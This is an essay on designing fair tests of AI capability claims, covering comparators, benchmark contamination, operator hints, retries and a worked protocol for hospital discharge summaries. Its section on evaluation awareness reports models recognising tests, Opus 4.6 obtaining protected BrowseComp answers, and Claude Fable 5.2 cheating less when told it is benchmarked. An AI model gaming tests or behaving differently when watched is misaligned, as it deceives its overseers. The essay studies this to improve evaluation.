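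The paper's most worrying result came from a test without a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no explanation and 15% when they had one. The explanations had described the corrupted figures as though they made sense. A third group with mismatched explanations would have shown whether that content made the judges miss more unreliable forecasts or whether any fluent paragraph would have had the same effect.

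### ELIZA as a weak comparator

An old program can serve as a comparator when no good sham exists. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, included ELIZA among the machines it tested. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that imitates a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. In each test, a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

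Judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, they took it for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real people.

ELIZA differs from GPT-4.5 in almost every way, so it is not a placebo, but it does provide a check on the judges. If they had been guessing, every machine would have scored about 50%, which would have looked like a successful imitation of a person. ELIZA's low score rules that out. It also shows that the judges were fallible, since they took a program that understands nothing for the human in nearly a quarter of its trials.

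Beating ELIZA shows little about what made GPT-4.5 convincing. A better comparator for that is GPT-4.5 without the instructions to play a character, which judges chose only 36% of the time. Because only the instructions changed, this comparison comes close to the strict definition of a placebo. It supports a narrower claim than the paper's title does, namely that GPT-4.5 passed when it was instructed to play a character.

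### Help that nobody can fake

A programmer finds out within minutes whether a coding assistant works. An assistant that gives bad answers wastes time, so it is harmful rather than inert, and one that gives no answers is obviously broken. A tester could secretly substitute an older model, but that would measure the value of the upgrade, not whether AI helps at all.

METR's early 2025 trial had no sham condition. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

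Even though everyone knows its result, the random draw prevents developers from saving the easy tasks for the AI and, on average, balances the two sets of tasks in every respect, including ones nobody has thought of. The difference in time is therefore an effect of permission to use AI. But the draw cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of knowing it is available. Developers may have tried harder without AI to prove a point, or relaxed when they had it.

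The missing blind is not a serious problem for this result. The developers thought AI was helping, so their belief would probably have sped them up if it had any effect, but they were slower. The fake-AI experiments also suggest that belief alone changes performance very little. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool wants to know the combined effect of the tool and belief in it anyway, since the staff will know they have it.

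The follow-up, which METR (2026) published in February, ran into a different difficulty. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR reports a "speedup" of −18% for the returning developers (range −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (range −15% to +9%). These figures are changes in the time taken, so the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both ranges include zero. On the same scale, the first trial's result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI.

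METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

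A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Five take ten hours each by hand and eight with AI, and the other five take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. Using AI for everything cuts the total from 150 hours to 50, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial finds a saving of 20%, which is correct for those tasks but far below the saving across all ten.

Losing tasks after the draw does more damage, because the two sets are then no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but abandons every twenty-hour job assigned to be done by hand. The finished tasks then average ten hours by hand and five with AI, so AI appears to save 50% of the time. This makes the comparison unfair even for the tasks in the trial,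 and the random draw can't prevent it.

Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR is considering trials in which it sets the tasks itself. This would stop developers from choosing convenient tasks, but those who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part.

Asking people is cheaper, but their beliefs can again affect the results. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Knowing about the developers who had misjudged their speed by 40 percentage points probably influenced the staff's estimates, and may have made them either more realistic or too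 pessimistic.

### What therapy chatbots have had to beat

Therapy chatbots need a placebo more than coding tools do, because their trials usually measure outcomes with a questionnaire about how the patient feels. The best-known trial, summarised in the research centre C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, had no placebo. In it, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more than the people who waited. The summary recommends that future trials give the control group something to do.

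According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among Therabot users. That figure includes people who would have recovered anyway. Subtracting the improvement in the waiting-list group removes natural recovery, but leaves the combined effect of the therapy, the daily reminders, about six hours of conversation, and the hope that comes with a new treatment. People on a waiting list may also feel worse because they missed out.

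Trials of mental health chatbots commonly compare them with something other than a chatbot. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, lists what the control groups received in one set of 18 trials. Five used a waiting list, two gave no treatment, and most of the others offered books, information or the usual care. None used another chatbot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, excluded from their meta-analysis any trial whose control group had a chatbot. The average benefit they found, 0.30 standard deviations, could therefore come from good therapy or just from pleasant company.

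Two trials came closer to a sham. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assigned 148 Chinese students to a therapy chatbot called XiaoE, a small-talk chatbot called Xiaoai or an e-book about depression. The Xiaoai and e-book groups covered the same daily themes as the XiaoE group, such as self-esteem. After a week, XiaoE's users had fewer symptoms than either other group, and they still did a month later.

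This suggests that chatting with a machine about self-esteem does not fully explain XiaoE's benefit. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the therapy, however, because XiaoE also had guided exercises, a gratitude journal and reminders. He and colleagues call the trial single-blind, but a student given a small-talk bot or a book can guess that it is not the treatment under test.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a much stronger comparator. For three weeks, 44 people talked to ChatMind, an app built around a short form of therapy that concentrates on solutions, while 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 did neither. On a 27-point scale of depression, ChatMind's users improved by 2.67 points more than the people with no chatbot, and ChatGPT's users by 2.47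 points more. With ChatGPT in the place of the placebo, the sum from the start of this section is:

2.67 ≈ 0.19 + 2.47

Nearly all of the benefit came from what the two chatbots had in common. ChatMind's special design might account for 0.19 points, but that difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error is more than two points either way. ChatMind may also have been at a disadvantage because only 39% of its users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Possibly fewer finished because ChatMind's users needed a promotional code to get in.

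ChatGPT is not inert, so the trial does not show that therapy chatbots are only placebos. Someone who describes a problem to ChatGPT will probably get some of the same advice that a therapy app gives. The 2.47 points might come from good counselling, attention or hope, and the trial cannot separate these because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Neither chatbot clearly did better than no treatment on the trial's other measures, which were a second depression scale, anxiety and well-being.

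The strength of the comparator may explain why XiaoE outperformed its control and ChatMind did not. A small-talk bot from 2021 is much easier to outperform than ChatGPT. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a wider review published in November 2025, found that chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations on average across 21 trials, but found no significant benefit in the trials whose control groups had some other activity. These trials may also have differed in other ways, so the comparator is only the most obvious explanation.

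| Comparator | Example | What a better result for the therapy chatbot would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Therabot | The whole package is better than waiting |
| Information or a book | XiaoE | It is better than reading about the problem |
| Small-talk chatbot | XiaoE | It offers more than conversation with a machine |
| General-purpose chatbot | ChatMind | Its special design adds something to what ChatGPT already gives |
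| The same app without its therapeutic instructions | No example among these trials | The therapeutic method itself works |

A health service with long queues could reasonably settle for the first comparison, because its patients would otherwise be waiting. Deslon argued that imagination is worth having if it heals, and his argument applies to these patients. A company that charges extra for a special therapeutic method needs the last comparison.

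That trial would be unusually easy to run. ChatMind's developers made it from a general model by adding written instructions and some software around it. They could remove the therapeutic instructions for half the users and leave the name, screen, reminders and promotional code unchanged. Both versions would have to keep the detector for talk of suicide. Most users probably could not tell which version they had, because they would have no other to compare it with.

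## The subject: memorised answers, outside help and recognising the test

The commissioners could rely on their subjects being willing, unaware of which condition they were in, and uncoached during the trial. They had made sure that Deslon could not signal to the subjects.

An AI system may have read the answers during training, its operators may help it without meaning to, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Blind graders do not protect against these problems. For example, a proof that the model remembers looks as good to them as one it has worked out.

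### Answers the model has already seen

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. If a test's questions and answers are online, they may end up in the training text, and the model may later reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. It is as if the boy in the orchard trial had watched Deslon choose his tree before being blindfolded. A tester can't easily make a model forget what it has seen, but asking questions whose answers nobody has published serves the same purpose as the blindfold.

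SWE-bench Verified, the 500 programming problems for which METR's maintainers reviewed patches, never had that secrecy. Its problems come from open-source projects, so the human fix for each one is public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up the benchmark in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Software engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

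A programmer who fixes the bug properly will probably fail a test with a fault like this, while a model that has seen the original fix may pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the problem description had not asked for, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month gain. This does not show that memorisation produced the gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems and a few of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

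OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it could have revealed them, and OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. Gemini's answers are the most convincing evidence, because it reproduced details of one fix, including the line numbers, when GPT-5 had given it only the problem's identifier. These results show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores.

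OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a further audit by OpenAI, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

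On those figures, a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score about 70%, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% came from broken problems. Lax tests that pass incomplete fixes could account for much of this, since the audit's two reviews found such tests in 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark. The rest would have to come from luck or memory.

### First Proof

Mathematicians have many questions with unpublished answers, because they solve small problems on the way to larger results. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten such problems from their own research as *First Proof*. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They also posted the proofs in encrypted form, which fixed the answers without revealing them, and released the answers on 13 February.

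The models could search the internet freely because there was nothing to find. Free searching is a problem when a test's answers have been published. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model may come across them during the test. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained the protected answers.

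The blinding in First Proof had a small gap. To choose their ten questions, the mathematicians had tried about twenty on commercial models. They refused to let the conversations be used for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty. The mathematicians were careful to keep the answers private, so the companies' servers probably held questions without solutions.

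In these early trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think had one attempt at each question and struggled with many of them. Abouzaid and colleagues did not rerun the models or discuss the answers with them, although they expected that this would have improved the answers. The public then had about a week to try the questions with any system and any amount of human help. Nobody formally graded the results, so the first batch produced observations but no score.

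In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June. About thirty specialists graded the proofs, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Every proof came from an AI system, so the animal names hid which system had written it but could not remove a general prejudice against AI. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. On one problem, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. On another, in metric geometry, no system made real progress.

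The score of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems and 39 proofs, so it overstates what a user with one system should expect. But the problems were harder than a random sample would have been. The organisers wanted problems without a standard solution, and several strong models, including GPT-5.5 at its high settings, had already failed all ten with a 30-minute limit. The difference between February and June does not measure how much the models improved, because the problems, the time allowed and the testing procedure all changed.

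An unpublished answer may still resemble a published one. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar one. Several solutions reused that paper's wording line by line, and even its labels, without citing it. Adapting a known proof is a useful skill that mathematicians rely on constantly, but it is weaker evidence that a model can find new ideas, even though the exact question was new.

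It also matters who keeps the test problems and answers secret. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a large set of private mathematics problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI trains on them, but outsiders have to trust the company, much as the commissioners would have had to trust Deslon if he alone had kept the list of trees. For the second batch, First Proof's contributors promised not to work for AI companies until the end of September, though the project accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

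### Clever Hans and his questioners

A subject that doesn't know the answers beforehand can still get them from the people running the test. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answered by tapping a hoof. His owner, von Osten, sincerely believed that Hans could read, count and calculate. To test this, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst asked each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907).

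| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

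Pfungst next used large blinders to find out how Hans got the answers. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners made two small, involuntary movements. They leaned forward after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up when he reached the right number, which made him stop.

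Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeped, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted these doubtful cases as ones in which the horse could not see. This put Hans's accuracy without seeing anyone at about 53%, compared with 24% in the tests where he really couldn't see. The difference suggests that the commissioners were right to take trouble over their eiderdown blindfold.

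A bystander could spoil a test too. Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates while his keeper, who knew the answers, stood nearby. When Pfungst chose dates too remote for the keeper to work out, Hans failed.

### Hints, retries and selection

The operator of a text-only language model can still give the answer away in writing. Someone who knows that a proof goes wrong in its fourth step may ask the model to look at that step again. Even "Are you sure?" is a hint if the operator writes it only after wrong answers. The model can then do as Hans did and keep going until the questioner seems satisfied. Unlike von Osten's head movements, these hints leave a record, so anyone with the full transcript can look for them.

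Retries can have the same effect without any hint. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that is right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts, and a nearly 99% chance in twenty. An operator who knows the answer can pick out a correct attempt and publish it as an example of what the model can do.

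Whether this is misleading depends on how the right attempt is identified. If a proof checker or a set of good tests can identify it, the model and the checker together succeed 67% of the time, and a customer can use them in the same way. If only a person who already has the answer can identify it, the customer has five answers and no way to choose between them.

A claim about a model should therefore state what help it had and how many attempts it made. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, offers a template for such claims, in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools will do some research tasks, at some expense, with some level of human supervision and some rate of success. Two people who disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" may only have filled in the blanks differently.

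In First Proof's first batch, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much the systems had done alone. For the second, the organisers ran every system themselves, on machines they controlled, to prevent operators from helping. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without further interaction. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed" under these rules. The rules also required public models and open code, which kept companies from entering unreleased models.

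### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Outsiders had no such control over the most famous AI result of autumn 2026. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that they can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company started the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It used roughly 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars.

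Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the same problem about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had also used language models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster believed that their conversations with Codex were private, and he does not know how OpenAI reconstructed the details of their approach so quickly. By his account in Scientific American, he asked the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether the model had been given access to those conversations, and Bubeck said no but would not say whether its training had involved user data.

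In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI says Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that, in a separate dispute, Bubeck denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit and apologised for one remark.

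The dispute affects what we can conclude about the model from the proof, but not the theorem itself, since a proof is equally valid wherever the idea came from. Buckmaster's case rests on timing and similarity, which are reasons to investigate but not evidence of copying. Both sides could also have innocently drawn the approach from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Buckmaster credits for much of his success. OpenAI's denial is specific, but OpenAI is an interested party and only it can inspect the relevant records. An independent search of the training data for the disputed conversations would be far more persuasive than either side's statement.

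The rumours, which nobody disputes, raise a milder version of the same concern. Knowing that someone has probably solved a problem gives a company a hint that it is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. The hint contains no mathematics, but anyone who claims that the model can solve such problems should mention that its operators chose this one when they had reason to think a solution existed.

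### When a model recognises the test

The commissioners disguised Mademoiselle B.'s secret treatment as an errand about some sewing. A tester who wants to know how an AI system behaves in ordinary use needs to disguise the test in a similar way, but recent models often recognise that they are being tested.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the measured rates depend heavily on the definition. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a rate of 96% for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. That rate includes every case in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the report that accompanies the model, gives 43%. The blogger cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation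 awareness* (2026) that Anthropic's figure includes only transcripts in which the model's internal activity seemed to connect its awareness of a test to a choice it made.

| Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considering that this might be an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness that seems to shape a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
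| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 32% |

The first two rates also come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how often suspicion changes behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

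These rates don't show whether suspicion made the model do better or worse, which is what a tester most needs to know. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about the direction or size of this effect. A tester can measure it by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same, as the commissioners did with their patients.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a quick experiment of this kind on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, an added line at the start told the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, they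 suggest that a recognisable test could make Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it is. The model also had a cheating rate near zero on most of peralice's other trap tasks, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling the models only that they were being tested did not change their performance significantly. Telling them the test's true purpose and telling them a false one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions.

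The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether it matters to tell a model that it is being tested. One possible explanation is that peralice's line also stated what the test measured. On this reading, the model's guess about the test's purpose matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. The commissioners had similarly explained the sensations reported by the poor patients at Passy as guesses at what would please the company.

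In 1784, giving a patient sewing as the reason for her visit was a fair way to make sure that she did not expect treatment. A model, however, may suspect a test even if it is not told about one. If it already does so in nearly every run, adding a line that announces a test changes little, and the tester may wrongly conclude that awareness has no effect.

A model that suspects it is being tested may score too high or too low on a test of capability. The score will be too high if the model works more carefully than it would for a customer, or recalls the answers to a benchmark it recognises. It will be too low if the model misjudges what the test rewards, or holds back because it expects a high score to have unwelcome results. A tester therefore can't correct for the model's suspicion by taking a fixed number of points off every score.

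### Starting again from the same state

In one respect an AI system is a much better subject than anyone the commissioners had. They could test Mademoiselle B. only in one condition after another, so earlier trials might have affected later ones. A tester can save a model's state and run copies of it in different conditions, so no copy is tired or has learned from another's trial. If the commissioners could have done this with Mademoiselle B., they could have started from the moment she sat down in each of three conditions: with a physician behind the paper, with nobody behind it (which they never tried), and with a physician openly in front of her.

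Running every condition on the same tasks also makes a test more precise. Some tasks are much harder than others, and if each condition has its own set, one may get the easier tasks by luck. Suppose that scores vary between tasks with variance σ² and that ρ is the correlation between a task's scores in the two conditions. With *n* tasks in each condition, the variance of the difference between the two averages is:

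separate tasks: 2σ² ÷ *n*

same tasks: 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

If ρ is 0.8, using the same tasks gives the same precision with a fifth as many runs.

Restarting can also help disguise a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same opening. The new model responds to what real users wrote instead of an invented scenario. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this method, deployment simulation, among those the company uses.

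A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same state can differ, and each condition needs several runs. Between runs, the tester has to restore everything the model can alter, such as files and databases, or one run may affect the next. Restarting a contaminated model doesn't remove the contamination, because every copy has the same memory.

OpenAI could avoid the contamination if it has kept a model whose training ended before Buckmaster's first relevant prompt. It could give that model the Navier–Stokes problem without access to anything published since. A proof would show that the model had not needed the prompts, but a failure would be much weaker evidence that the prompts were needed, because an older model may simply be less capable.

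## A worked protocol for a claimed capability

Suppose a company claims that its model writes hospital discharge summaries as well as physicians do. A discharge summary sets out a patient's diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up, mainly for the general practitioner (GP) who takes over the patient's care. Figures in this protocol are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

Real studies of this claim have had different results. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 1,294 summaries from five hospital sites. Reviewers were 22.2 percentage points more likely to sign off a summary with few or no edits if GPT-4o mini had written it. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a San Francisco study of 100 cases, blinded reviewers liked both kinds about equally but found an average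 of 2.91 errors in the AI summaries and 1.82 in the physicians'. Both results may be right, since the studies differed in their hospitals, patients and measures of quality.

### Wording the claim so that it can fail

"As good as those of physicians" could survive almost any result. If graders preferred the physicians' summaries, the company could reply that the hospital had used the wrong settings, or that a newer version does better. So the testers and the company first agree on a longer version:

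> Version 3 of the model, with its standard settings and one attempt per patient, writes discharge summaries for adults leaving general medical wards. GPs who do not know the source of each summary prefer the model's to the ward physician's ordinary one in more than 45% of pairs. Two weeks later, the share of patients taking a medicine wrongly is less than three percentage points higher among those sent home with the model's summaries than among those sent home with physicians' summaries.

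The 45% and the three points are the largest losses the hospital would accept. The standard settings matter because a developer can make a model's output less random for a test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this just to get steadier scores, partly because it changes the model's behaviour.

The claim also has to specify whether a physician edits the summaries. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 physicians in Kyoto write summaries for six simulated patients. Blinded experts gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to summaries that physicians wrote from scratch, 7.8 to AI drafts that physicians had edited, and 6.0 to the same drafts unedited. A company could truthfully report the 7.8 and let buyers think it was the score for the model's work alone. The graders in this protocol therefore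 see unedited summaries.

Sending unedited summaries home with patients would be reckless, so in the patient part of the trial a second physician checks every summary, whether a physician or the model wrote it, corrects only dangerous errors and logs each correction. This check is imperfect. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which physicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from AI drafts but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Without the log, equal patient outcomes could hide the fact that the checkers had corrected dangerous errors in far more of the model's summaries.

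### A patient outcome and a graded outcome

The primary outcome is whether the patient is taking any medicine wrongly two weeks after going home. Deaths are too rare to compare in a trial of reasonable size, and patients return to hospital for many reasons unrelated to the summary. A researcher who does not know who wrote the summary phones each patient and compares the medicines they take with a list that a hospital pharmacist made at discharge. The pharmacist works from the prescriptions, not the summary, so that an error in the summary can't end up in the list.

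The graded outcome is which of two summaries of the same case the grader prefers. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, also asked blinded physicians for an overall preference between paired summaries, though each summary was only a sentence long. Scoring each summary out of five instead can hide differences. When Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, asked clinicians at a Dutch hospital to score 292 pairs, the median score for correctness was 5 out of 5 for both the AI-generated and the physician-written summaries, which left little room for either to score higher.

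The graders are GPs, because GPs have to use the summaries. They also get the patient's hospital record. Mehri and colleagues' raters did not have the record, which is realistic, since GPs seldom do. Those raters reported no invented details, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because a rater without the record cannot recognise a plausible invention.

The claim passes only if the model passes on both outcomes. This prevents the company from choosing the more flattering one, but it makes the test harder to pass. If a model that equals the physicians has an 80% chance of passing each part, and the two results are independent, its chance of passing both is 64%. Raising that to 80% would take about a third more cases and patients in each part.

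### Comparators and cases

The main comparator is the summary that a ward physician actually wrote. For the graded part, the testers take these from the files, so that nobody has written more carefully because of the test. Ordinary summaries can be a low standard, though. In the London study, reviewers gave 45.1% of the physicians' summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information, compared with 26.2% of the AI ones. A model could match such summaries and still be poor. For 100 of the cases, therefore, a senior physician with no other duties that day writes a third summary, which indicates how good a summary can be. (A sham isn't needed here, because the claim concerns the model's work and not one ingredient of it.)

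After the company has delivered the model, the testers draw cases at random from all eligible discharges, using only records that the company has never had. They draw at random because convenient cases may not be typical. The Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week that Mehri and colleagues studied, but only 300 had a finished letter from a physician, and the researchers could not check whether those 300 resembled the rest. The testers also delete any draft summary from the record before the model reads it, as Mehri and colleagues did, because the model could otherwise copy the physician's work that its own summary will be compared with.

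### What the graders see

Both summaries appear in the same typeface under the same headings, without names, signatures or times. The testers don't change the wording. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite all their research proposals in one style, but doing that here would be dangerous because the model could expand an abbreviation wrongly or drop a dose. It might also fix a physician's muddled sentence, which the graders should be judging too.

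Length is a harder problem. In the Dutch study, physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966, while the model's averaged 124 and ranged from 68 to 176. Anyone who knew this could tell that a physician had written a 300-word summary. But trimming the long summaries would remove content. Raters found the physicians' summaries more complete and the model's more concise, and length probably contributed to both judgements. The testers therefore leave length unchanged and also report the win rate among pairs that differ in length by less than a fifth.

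A computer randomizes which summary goes on the left, which cases each GP judges, and the order of those cases. Takayama and colleagues gave every physician the same six cases in the same order, so they could not separate the difficulty of a case from practice or tiredness.

In the patient part, the computer assigns each patient to a summary written by the model or by a physician. Ward staff must not know the next assignment before they enrol a patient, or they could keep complicated patients away from the model. Concealment also makes dropouts less worrying. In Kyoto, four of the 21 physicians withdrew, but all did so before they knew their group.

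### Checks on the graders

Each GP judges 15 ordinary pairs and three check pairs, which look like the ordinary ones but do not count towards the result. In one check pair, the summaries are identical except for a serious error that the testers have added to one, such as a tenfold overdose. The other two check pairs repeat earlier pairs with left and right swapped.

These checks matter because careless grading pushes a win rate towards 50%, which helps a company that only has to show a near tie. Suppose the GPs really prefer the physicians' summaries in 60% of pairs but record the wrong choice 30% of the time. The model's observed win rate is then:

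0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

Graders who misjudge 30% of pairs would turn a clear loss at 40% into a near tie at 46%. The repeated pairs would reveal this, because such graders would give the same verdict both times only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Under the plan, which is fixed in advance, the graded part is uninformative if the GPs miss more than a fifth of the planted errors or contradict themselves on more than 30% of the repeats.

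GPs who take no part in the main test judge 800 labelled pairs, half with the correct labels and half with the labels reversed. If each pair is a different case, this measures the label effect to within about seven percentage points.

The GPs in the main test wait until they have finished the last pair, then look again at five pairs and guess which summary in each a model wrote. The testers should expect the blinding to be imperfect. The experts in Kyoto correctly identified 75.9% of the summaries that physicians had written from scratch and 60.4% of those that physicians had edited from AI drafts. Random guessing among the three kinds of document would have been right about a third of the time.

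### How many comparisons the test needs

The testers want to be able to tell a win rate of 55% from one of 50%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. In *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) = 0.5 ÷ √*n*

To count as significant, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. It has an 80% chance of getting that far only if the true rate is another 0.84 standard errors further out. The five-point gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

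0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5 ÷ √*n*

√*n* = 28, so *n* = 784

Halving the gap to 2.5 points would quadruple the number to 3,136.

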